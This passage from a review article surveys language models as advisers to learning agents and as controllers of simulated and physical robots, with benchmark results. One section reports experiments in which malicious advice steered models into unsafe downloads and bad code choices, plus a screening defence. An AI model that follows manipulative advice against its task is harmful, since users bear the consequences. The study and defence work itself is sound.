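Calibration appears far more important here, particularly on the 8×8 grid, which is larger than the one BERT trained on. But Bhatta and colleagues also used a single seed, and one of their checks suggests that results can change sharply for no obvious reason. They tried nine combinations of dropout rate and number of runs per prompt on the 4×4 grid. Eight gave almost the same area under the reward curve, about 2,050. The ninth, with 5% dropout and four runs, gave 599, and its agent typically used all 50 permitted steps. Yet 5% dropout with eight runs and 10% dropout with four both worked well. The drop of about 1,450 points is roughly four times the 349-point difference between calibrated and uncalibrated advice on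 the same grid.

It is also unclear whether overconfidence was the problem. The uncalibrated adviser had an expected calibration error of 0.33. If its advice was right 99.17% of the time on the states used to measure this, overconfidence can account for at most 0.0083 of the error, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The rest would have to be underconfidence. Under the mixing rule, an underconfident adviser leaves too many decisions to an agent that has barely started learning. Calibration may therefore have helped by increasing the weight of good advice rather than by reducing the weight of bad advice.

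### Asking only when advice is worth its cost

BERT is small enough to consult at every step, but frequent calls to a larger model can be slow and expensive. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) treats asking for advice and following it as separate decisions.

Their agent asks only if it has calls left in its budget and

estimated gain − error margin ≥ cost of asking

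The agent has to estimate the gain from asking before it sees the answer. It predicts which replies the adviser might give and how likely each is, works out what it would do after each, and compares the expected reward with what it would get without asking.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the adviser will recommend what the agent was going to do anyway, which gains nothing. There is a 30% chance that it will recommend a better action that would add 0.10 to the reward, and a 10% chance that its reply will be unreadable or recommend an action the agent would reject. The estimated gain from asking is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. Subtracting an error margin of 0.01 leaves 0.02, so the agent asks if the penalty for asking is 0.01, but not if it is 0.03.

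This differs from asking whenever the agent is uncertain. An agent may be very uncertain about how much reward each action will bring but still be able to identify the best one. Asking may also be worthwhile in a familiar state if a small error in the agent's estimates would change its choice.

Once the agent has an answer, it applies a separate test before acting on it. For each action, the agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on the reward it expects. It can follow the advice only if

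lower bound of the advised action ≥ highest upper bound of any action − tolerance

Suppose the agent estimates the value of the advised action at between 0.58 and 0.68, and the value of its own choice at between 0.50 and 0.70. No other action has an upper bound above 0.70. With a tolerance of 0.2, the advice passes because its lower bound, 0.58, is more than 0.70 − 0.2 = 0.50. If the bounds are correct, the advised action is at most 0.12 worse than the best one. The agent follows the advice because the advised action also has a higher average estimate, 0.63 compared with 0.60 for the agent's own choice.

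If the agent knew less about the advised action, it might put the action's value between 0.40 and 0.86. The average would still be 0.63, but the advice would fail the test because 0.40 is less than 0.86 − 0.2 = 0.66. The test therefore tends to reject unfamiliar actions. This makes the test safer, but a beginner is unfamiliar with most actions and may need advice about them.

Shihab and colleagues tried the method in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. In GoToObj the agent must walk to an object in a room, and GoToLocal adds other objects as distractions. The advisers were two small language models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no training on these tasks. Each agent began with some experience and then played 60 episodes, and the researchers repeated this with 20 seeds. For the smaller adviser, the table gives average reward per episode and total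 calls over the 60 episodes.

| When the agent asks | GoToObj reward | Calls | GoToLocal reward | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always, within its budget | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When worth the cost | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking was worse than never asking on both tasks. The adviser's mistakes, repeated at nearly every step, overrode a policy that was improving without them. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison found the opposite, most likely because their advice was better. Their BERT had learned the task from an oracle, and their agent could do very little alone. The larger Qwen model did not solve the problem. Always following it gave 0.057 on GoToObj and 0.061 on GoToLocal.

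An agent that asked for advice only when it seemed worthwhile gained about 0.03 in reward on GoToObj with either adviser, using about 80 calls instead of 3,400. That is nearly a third more reward than the agent earned alone, though the 95% margin of error is about 0.016, so the true gain could be half as large. On GoToLocal, the agent gained nothing but still made around 60 calls, so it did not detect that advice was useless on that task.

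Shihab and colleagues tested whether the gain came from choosing the right moments to ask or just from asking less often. They gave other agents the same number of calls, which some used at random moments and others used early in the episode. The selective agent clearly beat random timing only on GoToObj with the smaller adviser, by 0.019, and it did not clearly beat early asking in any of the four comparisons. On this evidence, asking early and then stopping is much simpler than estimating the value of every question and works about as well.

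The benefit also seems to be temporary. In a longer run on GoToObj, the selective agent was ahead after 60 and 120 episodes, but by episode 500 its lead was 0.016, which is within the margin of error of 0.022. The agent may have learned by then what the adviser could tell it. Even a temporary head start can be valuable when each attempt is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot.

The selection rule did work in a small artificial problem, where Shihab and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each question. Across 24 seeds, the agent earned 0.027 more than it did without advice. It asked about once every eight episodes, while the agent that always sought advice made 7.8 calls per episode. This suggests that the rule is sound but its inputs are hard to estimate with a real language model.

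One source of trouble was the error margin, which Shihab and colleagues calculated by conformal prediction, aiming to cover the true error 90% of the time. It did so overall, but only 47% of the time in the cases where advice could make a difference. Calibrating those cases separately raised this to 85%. A stricter margin that would have justified a mathematical guarantee was 2.14, more than any question could gain. With it, the agent never asked any.

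The test for whether to follow advice also had mixed results. When Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted some replies, the test let through about 47% of the corrupted ones and 65% of the correct ones. At those rates, if half of all replies were corrupted, 42% of the advice the agent followed would still be bad. The agents did slightly better with the test switched off, because it also blocked about a third of the good advice.

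*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors* (Toral and Lazebnik, 2025) used a schedule close to the simple "ask early" rule. The chance that an agent asked for advice at a given step started at 100%, fell to 10% over the first 1,000 to 3,000 steps, and stayed there. The experiments covered Blackjack, Connect Four and Snake, three RL algorithms, and three small language models with no training or examples for the games. Some agents could also reuse each piece of advice up to three times when they returned to the same state.

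Toral and Lazebnik report 54 configurations and conclude that tutoring significantly speeds up learning, but their results only weakly support this. They list scores for 40 combinations with advice, and only 15 beat the same algorithm on the same game without advice. Six of the 15 come from one algorithm, DQN, on Snake. Without advice, DQN did unusually badly on that game, scoring 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best adviser raised this to 0.60, but A2C scored 0.597 on Snake without advice, so switching algorithms would have helped about as much as adding an adviser.

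The averages are also misleading. Agents advised by the best adviser, DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, averaged 0.606, compared with 0.581 for agents without advice. But the first average covers only DQN on Blackjack and Snake, while the second covers all nine pairs of algorithm and game. On Blackjack, DQN scored slightly lower with DeepSeek-R1's advice than without it.

Reusing advice improved the score in 10 of 20 comparisons, which is what we would expect by chance. Reuse did save hours of waiting, because DeepSeek-R1 took about 30 seconds to answer in Blackjack and 208 seconds in Connect Four. Training still took considerably longer with a tutor than without one. All of these results come from only three repetitions, so many of the smaller differences, in either direction, may be noise.

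### Learning from flawed demonstrations

Demonstrations avoid these delays because the adviser is used mostly before the agent starts. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write programs that play grid-world tasks by rules such as "if the key is directly ahead, pick it up". Each program can produce as many demonstrations as the agent needs. Kadkol and Wong still had to watch each program play and describe any mistakes to Claude. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest needed about six rounds.

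Programs that received only the view in front of the agent sometimes got stuck. The agent either oscillated, alternating between the same few actions, or looped, walking around the room to an earlier position and repeating the same route. Such a program chooses each action from the current view alone, so the same view always leads to the same action and the loop never ends.

Kadkol and Wong compared two ways for an agent to use demonstrations like these, both with DQN, which learns an estimated value for each action in each situation. The direct way is to train these estimates on the recorded actions from successful episodes only. The agent then starts out behaving much like the program, mistakes included.

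Their alternative teaches the agent which situations are promising but not what to do in them:

1. A network learns to imitate the program.
2. The imitator plays the task, and the researchers record how much reward followed each situation.
3. Another network learns to predict that reward from the situation.
4. DQN starts with this prediction as its estimate for every action in the situation.

An agent trained this way might at first rate standing at an open door with the key as good, but rate going through the door and turning away equally. Failed episodes are useful too, because they show which situations don't lead to success. With either method, the agent also follows the program for a quarter of its actions at the start of learning. That share falls to 2.5% after a fifth of the training.

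Kadkol and Wong measured the effect of bad advice on a task in which an agent had to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. They started with a working program for the task, which has eight sub-skills, and replaced one or two of the sub-skills with random actions. They ran each test with five seeds.

Without advice, DQN earned almost nothing. With the method based on promising situations, most agents that learned from a program with one damaged skill reached a reward of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. The program that moved randomly when it should have looked for the door earned only 0.56 by itself, and the one that moved randomly when it should have looked for the box earned about 0.2. The agents that learned from these two programs both ended up near 0.9, though the second took far longer. When the program could find neither the door nor the box,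 the agent levelled off at around 0.6.

Agents that copied the same flawed programs directly did less well. They started with higher rewards, but these fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and a million steps, as new learning overwrote the copied behaviour. By two million steps, the rewards of most agents with one damaged skill had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7.

Flawed advice can therefore be useful if the agent is free to depart from it. But random actions are a milder flaw than a loop, which would keep a program from ever picking up a key. An agent that moves at random near the key will eventually pick it up, which is why the programs with a damaged pick-up or door-opening skill still scored 0.88.

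Another of Kadkol and Wong's experiments suggests that systematic mistakes do more harm. They hand-wrote three programs to imitate the range of quality they had seen from language models, and had agents copy them directly. On the two simpler tasks, all three agents ended up with similar rewards. On the task with the box, the worst program often did things in the wrong order, such as trying the door before fetching the key. The agent that copied it levelled off at a reward of about 0.1, while the agents that copied the better programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. Kadkol and Wong did not test their method based on promising situations on these programs, so it is unclear whether it would have helped with the worst one.

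### Language-model agents that follow bad advice

An RL agent can learn from its rewards that an adviser is unreliable, but a language model that performs a task only once has to judge the advice on its merits. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six recent models do this. The models had to find a safe download link for a video game, choose the best of several second-hand listings, or decide which of several code changes to accept. They worked alone, with advice meant to help them succeed, or with advice meant to make them fail. GPT-5 wrote both kinds of advice.

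| Task | Alone | Malicious advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Choosing a code change | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Choosing a listing | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Agents working alone succeeded 71% of the time on average. Good advice raised that rate by 20 points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40. If agents can't tell the two apart, the adviser has to be honest about two thirds of the time for them to do as well as they do alone. The figures for individual models are rough because each setting had only four to ten tasks, but all six models did worse on average with malicious advice. Gemini 3.6 Flash held up best, falling from 74% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.8 found a safe download in 75% of attempts when working alone and in none with malicious advice.

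Ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm than the malicious advice did in these experiments, because the malicious adviser argued against the right choice every time. An honest adviser is wrong only some of the time and doesn't tailor its arguments to mislead. However, an honest mistake can still look much the same to the agent, as a plausible argument for the wrong action.

A model that is good at a task can still be misled by a malicious adviser. In experiments from February 2026, Robinson and colleagues gave five older models Sokoban puzzles and an adviser that could see the solution. Without the adviser, GPT-5 solved every puzzle and Grok 4 Fast solved 98%. GPT-5 was the best of the five at resisting malicious advice, and Grok 4 Fast was the worst. Even when the researchers warned Grok 4 Fast that the adviser might be trying to mislead it, it did much worse than it had alone.

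The six newer models could judge the options fairly well but often did not act on that judgement when someone argued for the wrong one. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the actions, the models gave an average of −0.47 to those the malicious adviser wanted and +0.54 to those the good adviser wanted.

One remedy, a warning in the prompt, raised success with malicious advice from 31% to 49% but lowered success with good advice from 91% to 76%. Another, a "vigilance harness", screened the advice using the model's own ratings, with a threshold based on how well the model did alone. With the harness, success was 67% with malicious advice and 74% with good advice. Both figures are close to the 71% the models achieved alone, so the harness protected them mostly by making the advice matter less. At these rates, following the advice with neither remedy gives a higher success rate than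 using the harness only if the adviser is honest more than about 68% of the time.

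## Simulated robots guided by frontier models

A simulator calculates the physical results when the adviser moves a robot's arms and hands. A grasp can slip or a cup can tip over, and the adviser sees the result through simulated cameras before choosing the next movement. These tests therefore include perception, execution and feedback, which tests of written plans leave out, and researchers can still run hundreds of episodes without breaking anything.

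Results have improved quickly. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms, such as folding clothes, stacking bowls and inserting a key. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of its attempts and GPT-6-Astra in 22.5%. The best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard in September 2026 succeeded in 19.3%. On tasks that need precision, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in only 4% of its attempts.

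### Twelve benchmarks under generous conditions

In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported results for the same model on 12 benchmarks. To find the upper limit of the model's ability, the researchers changed the usual conditions in two ways.

First, the model prepared its package of notes wherever a benchmark supplied demonstrations, which other teams use to train robot policies. Besides instructions, movements and code, the package typically held pictures and checks for whether a step had worked. It stayed fixed during testing, and every episode began in a fresh session. The model adapted the recorded movements to each scene. In one task, it adjusted them for a work surface 4–5 cm higher or lower than the one in the demonstration.

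Second, they allowed up to ten times the normal number of steps. In most of the benchmarks, an episode unfinished at the normal limit continued, with any spilled or misplaced objects left where they were.

The table gives success rates in percent. The earlier results all come from runs at the normal limit.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier result | Normal limit | Ten times the limit |
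|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Familiar tabletop tasks with changes | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Long++ | Tabletop tasks in sequence, amid clutter | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Longer sequences | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| RoboDojo | Varied tasks with two arms | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| RoboLab | Tabletop tasks, no demonstrations | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| DexJoCo | Tasks for many-jointed hands | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
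| Bench2Dex | Two-handed tasks with such hands | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| SIMPLE | A humanoid moves and handles objects | 92.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| BEHAVIOR | Household chores | 14.8 | 37.0 | not tested |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following directions | 81.3 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following directions | 76.5 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| LHPR-VLN | Visiting several places in order | 5.3 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

In the RoboDojo row, GPT-6-Astra commanded the robot directly. The 54.2% at the normal limit in the study's summary table is for a different system, in which the model worked with a trained controller.

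Some of these scores are imprecise or come from easier conditions. Bench2Dex allowed only three attempts per task, so the 61.5% score (48 successes in 78 attempts) has a margin of error of about 11 points. On LIBERO-Long++ and LIBERO-Ultra-Long, the model received object positions, which a robot would normally have to work out from its cameras. For LHPR-VLN, the researchers kept only the 114 episodes out of 205 in which every target was visible from the reference route.

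Even so, LHPR-VLN had the lowest success rate of the 12. With the larger limit, the model reached 63% of the individual places but completed only 29% of the full sequences. That is close to the 25% expected if a sequence has three places and the model has an independent 63% chance of reaching each one.

### What the demonstrations added

The most direct measurement of the effect of demonstrations comes from SIMPLE. On four tasks with 120 episodes in all, success at the normal limit rose from 70.8% without notes to 90.8% with them. Psi-0, a specialist policy trained for the benchmark, scored 90.0%.

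The notes also made the robot's movements more efficient. In the 81 episodes that the model completed both with and without notes, the average number of steps fell from 377 to 210, and the time from 47 minutes to 31. But token use rose from 2.6 million to 6.4 million per episode. Preparing the notes took another 8.3 million tokens and an hour and a half for each task.

Extra steps could make up for the lack of demonstrations. With the larger step limit, the model succeeded in 79 of the 80 SIMPLE episodes that had complete results, whether or not it had notes. This may not hold for harder benchmarks, because SIMPLE's tasks leave little room for improvement.

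On RoboDojo, the value of the notes varied by type of task. The table below compares *An Unexpected Robot Policy*'s results without notes, from 2,100 episodes, with the later study's results, from 210 episodes. The two teams connected the model to the robot differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Type of task | No notes | With notes | With notes, ten times the limit |
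|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 28.3% | 75.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Open | 31.0% | 15.0% | 67.5% |

The "open" tasks in the last row have no demonstrations, so the model relied on notes about the other 34 tasks. At the normal limit, it succeeded in only 6 of 40 attempts and did worse than the version without notes. Notes about the wrong tasks may have misled it, though with so few successes the difference could be partly chance.

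A demonstration can lower a model's success rate even when it shows the right task. In the earlier study, GPT-6-Astra succeeded less often on RoboDojo when the prompt included a single demonstration recorded with the objects in different positions. The later study gave the model ten demonstrations per task and time to turn them into notes and programs. Either difference might explain why the later study's results were better.

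### What the extra steps cost

An average RoboDojo episode used 12.5 million tokens and 55 minutes of computation at the normal limit, and 38.6 million tokens and 3.6 hours at ten times that limit. The researchers estimate that a million tokens cost about a dollar, because nearly all were earlier input that the system had stored and could reuse cheaply.

By that estimate, an attempt cost about $12 at the normal step limit and $39 at the larger one. The success rate also tripled, so the cost per success hardly changed, rising from $45 to $47. Both costs would be too high for a household robot that stacks bowls.

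The averages don't show that some failures took a great deal of computation and time. In one task, storing a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, the model failed all five attempts at the larger limit, using an average of 138 million tokens and almost 19 hours per attempt.

The model was also slow on tasks that it nearly always completed. On LIBERO-Long++, an episode took 53 minutes and used a million tokens on average.

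### Advice to a trained controller

In all the results so far, GPT-6-Astra commanded the robot directly. The same study tested it as an adviser to π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the researchers fine-tuned on RoboDojo. This is the clearest available test of whether a frontier model can help a controller that has already learned to move a robot.

GPT-6-Astra only set subgoals in the open-loop version. In the closed-loop version, it reviewed the VLA's proposed movements after the system had converted them into positions of the robot's hands.

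All results below use the normal step limit. The success rates give equal weight to the five task types, and token counts are in millions.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 6.9% | none | none |
| Model sets subgoals, VLA acts unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 | 7 |
| Model commands the robot alone | 15.6% | 2.6 | 16 |
| Model reviews each proposed move | 23.6% | 7.7 | 32 |
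| Model reviews four moves at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 | 11 |
| Model commands alone, with notes | 29.7% | 9.6 | 32 |
| Model reviews two moves at a time, with notes | 54.2% | 19.3 | 36 |

The VLA made all the movements in both of the first two rows, so comparing them isolates the effect of the subgoals, which did not help. The most likely reason is that this VLA's main weakness was in carrying out movements, and telling it what to aim for doesn't fix that. With only about nine successes in 126 attempts, though, the test could have missed a small benefit.

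The VLA succeeded three to four times as often when GPT-6-Astra reviewed its movements as it did alone. This increase does not show that the review caught most of the VLA's errors, because GPT-6-Astra could also substitute its own movements and was already better at these tasks. A fairer baseline is GPT-6-Astra commanding the robot alone, which succeeded in about 20 of 126 attempts, compared with 30 when it reviewed every move and 33 when it reviewed four at a time. The VLA's proposals therefore probably helped, but the true gain could be much smaller than the 8 to 10 percentage points in the table.

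The three extra successes from less frequent review could easily be due to chance. The 64% reduction in tokens is much stronger evidence that checking every move was wasteful.

Adding notes to the review produced by far the best result. Notes raised the success rate by 28 to 31 percentage points with the VLA, compared with 14 points without it. The model may have used what it had learned from the demonstrations to judge the proposals better, but the researchers did not test this.

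On the Open tasks, the VLA alone succeeded 2% of the time, the model with notes 15%, and the model reviewing without notes 29%. With both review and notes, the success rate was 67%, which is hard to explain because neither the VLA nor the notes did well on these tasks separately. The 67% comes from only 24 attempts. However, a similar system scored 49.2% on the official RoboDojo leaderboard, so the high overall score does not seem to be due to chance.

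Adding a second agent also improved on direct control, as a trained controller had. The second agent looked at the outcome of GPT-6-Astra's actions and recommended continuing, adjusting or trying again. This raised the success rate from 15.6% to 24.7% and used only 7% more tokens. Language models often share each other's errors, which limits their value as checkers of written plans. But here the second agent could judge what had already happened, which is probably easier than predicting whether a plan will work.

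Findings from other studies differ on how much of the work to take away from the model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared direct control with a hybrid design on ten RoboDojo tasks, using the same starting scenes for both. The hybrid succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts and direct control in 13. The hybrid succeeded in all five attempts at folding clothes, compared with two for direct control. But direct control did better at classifying objects, with five successes out of five to the hybrid's three.

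Direct control did better on RoboMME, a benchmark in which the robot has to remember what it has seen, for instance to count events. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes when it commanded the hand itself. A system that used it as a planner for other controllers scored 79.1%, and the best trained policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%. The systems also differ in other ways, which may account for some of the 13-point gap. Still, the gap fits the idea that a trained controller helps most when the movement is difficult, and may hinder the robot when the main difficulty is deciding what to do.

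### Hand positions and joint angles

GPT-6-Astra's success also depended on the kind of command it had to give. On BEHAVIOR, it completed 1% of tasks when it had to specify arm joint angles and 37% when it specified where the hands should go. On RoboDojo, the same change raised success from 9.7% to 15.6%.

A simple arm with a shoulder, an elbow and two 30 cm segments shows why joint angles are difficult for a language model. Moving the hand straight outwards from 40 cm to 45 cm away from the shoulder takes a turn of about 7° at the shoulder and 14° at the elbow. Moving it the same distance from 50 cm to 55 cm takes about 10° and 20°. Real robot arms usually have six or seven joints. A language model can detect from a picture that a cup is 5 cm too far away, but the angles needed to reach it depend on the position of the whole arm. Standard software can calculate them exactly, so there is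 little reason to have the model estimate them.

A model can succeed when it has to send joint angles if it has software that converts between angles and hand positions. GPT-6-Astra had such software on SIMPLE, where it had to send joint angles for the humanoid's arms and fingers. A separate controller also turned its commands into movements of the whole body. A few months earlier, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had found this kind of help essential in *Claude plays robotics*. They gave several language models interfaces that ranged from motor commands to high-level instructions, and none could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy underneath.

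The number of movements per decision matters too. On RoboDojo, GPT-6-Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time when it looked at new images after every movement, and 11.4% when it had to commit to four movements at once. When it could choose between one and four each time, it succeeded 20.0% of the time and used less than half the tokens of the one-at-a-time version. These differences amount to only a handful of episodes, but *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), by another team, also reports that a better interface gave GPT-6-Astra a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens.

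### Three recurring failures

The researchers behind the 12-benchmark study examined videos and logs of episodes that failed even with extra steps. They found three common patterns.

In the first, GPT-6-Astra counted a failed step as a success. One RoboDojo task was to hang mugs on pegs. In the image from the robot's head camera, a mug's handle overlapped a peg, and the model took this as proof that the mug was hanging. It never confirmed that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. An adviser with this problem may not ask for help or try again, because it has not detected the failure.

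In the second, an early mistake made the task impossible or seemed to. During an assembly task in DexJoCo, the robot dropped a peg on the floor. The model treated the peg as out of reach and parked the arms with most of its steps unused. A larger step limit does not help in such a case. Where recovery was possible, it usually required a new approach rather than another try. While folding a pair of glasses, for example, the model switched to grasping them from the side, lifted them slightly to test its grip, and finished after the normal step limit had passed.

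The third pattern was undoing completed work. In one attempt at the laptop and headphones task, GPT-6-Astra put away the laptop and hung the headphones on their stand, but then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off. It ran out of steps before hanging them up again. The usual calculation for long tasks omits this risk because it is based on the assumption that correctly completed steps stay completed.

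### A humanoid that practises first

On November 25, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim, a test of newer models on a simulated humanoid. It allows a different kind of preparation from the 12-benchmark study. Each model gets five practice episodes per task, each in a different scene, and keeps only the notes and programs it writes. The test then scores the model in ten new scenes that differ in room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody to play. Each scored episode starts with a copy of those same notes and programs, so the model cannot learn from one scored scene to the next.

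Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100.

The average again combines very different results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal without moving a package, which every other model also did perfectly. It succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes, for a total of 61 successes.

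Almost all the models failed at two household chores. The first was to move a single dish from a table to a dishwasher rack, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes across all the models. The second was to load laundry from a chair into a washing machine, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the machine.

A language model can easily work out a sum or a melody, and pressing piano keys or sliding abacus beads requires little grasping. The chores require the robot to pick up an awkward or soft object, carry it, and let go of it inside a machine. The piano and abacus episodes alone would give a very misleading idea of how useful the robot would be in a kitchen.

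### Free mistakes, a finish signal and a paused world

Simulators make an adviser look better than it would on a real robot, partly because most mistakes have no lasting consequences. A gripper can hit the table a hundred times without damaging either. The rise from 27.6% to 81.9% on RoboDojo depended on this freedom to keep trying. Spills and dropped parts counted against the model, but wear, breakage and injury did not.

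The simulator also helps by deciding when the task is finished. RoboDojo ends an episode as soon as its success check passes, so the model can keep making adjustments until one works, even if it can't tell which one did. If the episode continues, that is also a clue that something is still wrong. In a jigsaw task on Bench2Dex, GPT-6-Astra reported that all four pieces formed the required rectangle but noted that the episode had not ended. It kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart.

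A household robot has to decide for itself when to stop, as the model did in the navigation benchmarks. In those benchmarks, allowing ten times the normal number of steps raised the success rate by only eight points. The extra steps may have helped even less than that, because the researchers appear to have rerun only the failed episodes and kept the earlier successes. Navigation also differs from handling objects in other ways, so having to decide when to stop may not be the main reason the gain was smaller than in object handling.

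The largest advantage is probably time, because the simulation paused while the model computed. RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while GPT-6-Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation per episode. The model succeeded in all five attempts at picking a matching object from a conveyor belt, but it used an average of 11 minutes of computation per attempt, during which a real belt would have kept moving.

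## Trials on physical robots and in homes where time passes

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also includes two kinds of test in which mistakes or delays have worse consequences than in the simulated benchmarks. In one, GPT-6-Astra controlled eight physical robots. In the other, it worked in a simulated home where food kept cooking and water kept running while the model generated its response.

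### Eight robots and no demonstrations

The physical robots were three single arms, two pairs of arms (one with simple grippers, the other with jointed fingers), two wheeled robots with arms, and a Unitree G1 humanoid. GPT-6-Astra received no demonstrations for any of them. For most of the robots, it used information people had written down, such as joint limits, camera positions, safety rules and available commands. Sometimes they added advice about the task, such as where to grip a cup.

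Most trials had a time limit of about an hour instead of a step limit. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the physical result without relying on the model's own report. Human judging was sensible because GPT-6-Astra had sometimes mistaken failure for success in simulation. Other models are unreliable judges too. In a test the researchers cite, vision-language models judged whether robots had assembled parts correctly with a balanced accuracy of at most 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

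The table shows the main results. Each end of the range is a one-sided 95% limit on the true success rate.

| Task | Successes | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 76% to nearly 100% |
| Folding cloth (one of the arms) | 2 of 4 | 10% to 90% |
| Navigation and search | 9 of 23 | 22% to 58% |
| Inserting a plug into a socket | 0 of 11 | 0% to 24% |

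The limit for the plug is easy to work out. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 11 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹¹. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 0.24

A robot that inserts the plug in almost one attempt out of four would still fail all 11 trials about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that every trial had the same chance of success, but the 11 trials used three different arms. Two of the arms had only three trials each, and three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

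The figure of 17 successes in 18 trials depends on which trials are counted. It appears to combine stacking blocks (6 of 6), stacking rolls of tape (3 of 3), nesting containers (3 of 3), and picking up a toy with the jointed fingers (3 of 3) and with the humanoid (2 of 3). The humanoid's toy was plush, so "rigid" is a loose description. The total seems to leave out three attempts to grasp a bottle, one of which succeeded, and three failed attempts to grasp the toy using code that GPT-6-Astra had written itself. Including those six trials would lower the success rate from 94% to 75%.

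The cloth results are even harder to interpret because the robots' operators used different standards. One arm folded cloth in 3 of 3 trials, but its operator counted any smaller, layered packet as folded, even with wrinkles and uneven edges. Another arm folded a towel twice and a dark-blue cloth once in two attempts. The successful attempt with the blue cloth took 196 minutes.

Even a clear standard for success may not match what the owner wants. One of the wheeled robots had to find a washing machine and press a button on it. The robot did this in both trials, but the wash cycle never started. The researchers attribute this to the machine, which runs only if someone presses Start soon after choosing a setting.

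The pair of arms with grippers succeeded in all 14 reported attempts at 12 tasks, such as stacking towel rolls into a pyramid and folding a T-shirt. The researchers present these attempts as demonstrations of what the model can do. The attempts show that one general-purpose model can coordinate two arms on a wide range of chores, but they don't establish a 100% success rate.

### Plugs, flowers and missing vacuum cleaners

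GPT-6-Astra tended to solve one part of the plug task without planning for the next. It picked up the plug without checking whether the plug could be inserted into the socket with that grip. On one arm, the plug then blocked the wrist camera's view of the socket, and the arm could not easily reach a position with a better view.

In one failed attempt, GPT-6-Astra pushed the plug until further small movements had little effect, backed off by 2.2 mm, and reported that it could not verify the insertion rather than falsely claiming success. The attempt took 117 tool calls and 10.6 million tokens, which the researchers estimate would cost about $11.

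A better view can make a task possible. When a single arm tried to put a flower in a vase, its wrist camera could not see the opening below the flower, and the flower ended up beside the vase. With two arms, GPT-6-Astra moved the free arm until its camera pointed at the opening, then inserted the flower. People who record demonstrations by remote control usually watch the robot from outside and rarely move its cameras to get a better view, so a policy that imitates their recordings has little chance to learn to do this. However, the one-arm and two-arm trials used different robots and included very few attempts.

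The model had much less help in the navigation trials. The robot had no map and no way to detect collisions, and it estimated its position from its commanded speeds, so errors could build up. GPT-6-Astra used each camera image to choose the next three points to drive to. It sometimes forgot that it had already reached the goal area. When told to pass a blue chair on the left, it sometimes checked the chair's side so often that it lost its way. It almost never planned a way out after a collision, and it never found the vacuum cleaner it was asked to look for. A robot with standard mapping software might do much better with the same adviser.

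### When people supply the skills

Jointed fingers are much harder to control than a gripper that only opens and closes. GPT-6-Astra wrote its own code to grasp a toy with them and failed in three one-hour trials. It also failed in a fourth after a person gave it a hint. With grasp routines written by people, it succeeded in all three trials, taking 9, 22 and 26 minutes.

All three main trials with human-written routines succeeded and the other three failed, but six trials is a very small sample. If the routines made no difference and three of the six trials were going to succeed anyway, only one of the 20 ways to distribute the successes would put them all in the trials with human-written routines, a probability of 5%. Even with the routines, the hand picked up a bottle in only one of three trials, after a person gave feedback late in the attempt.

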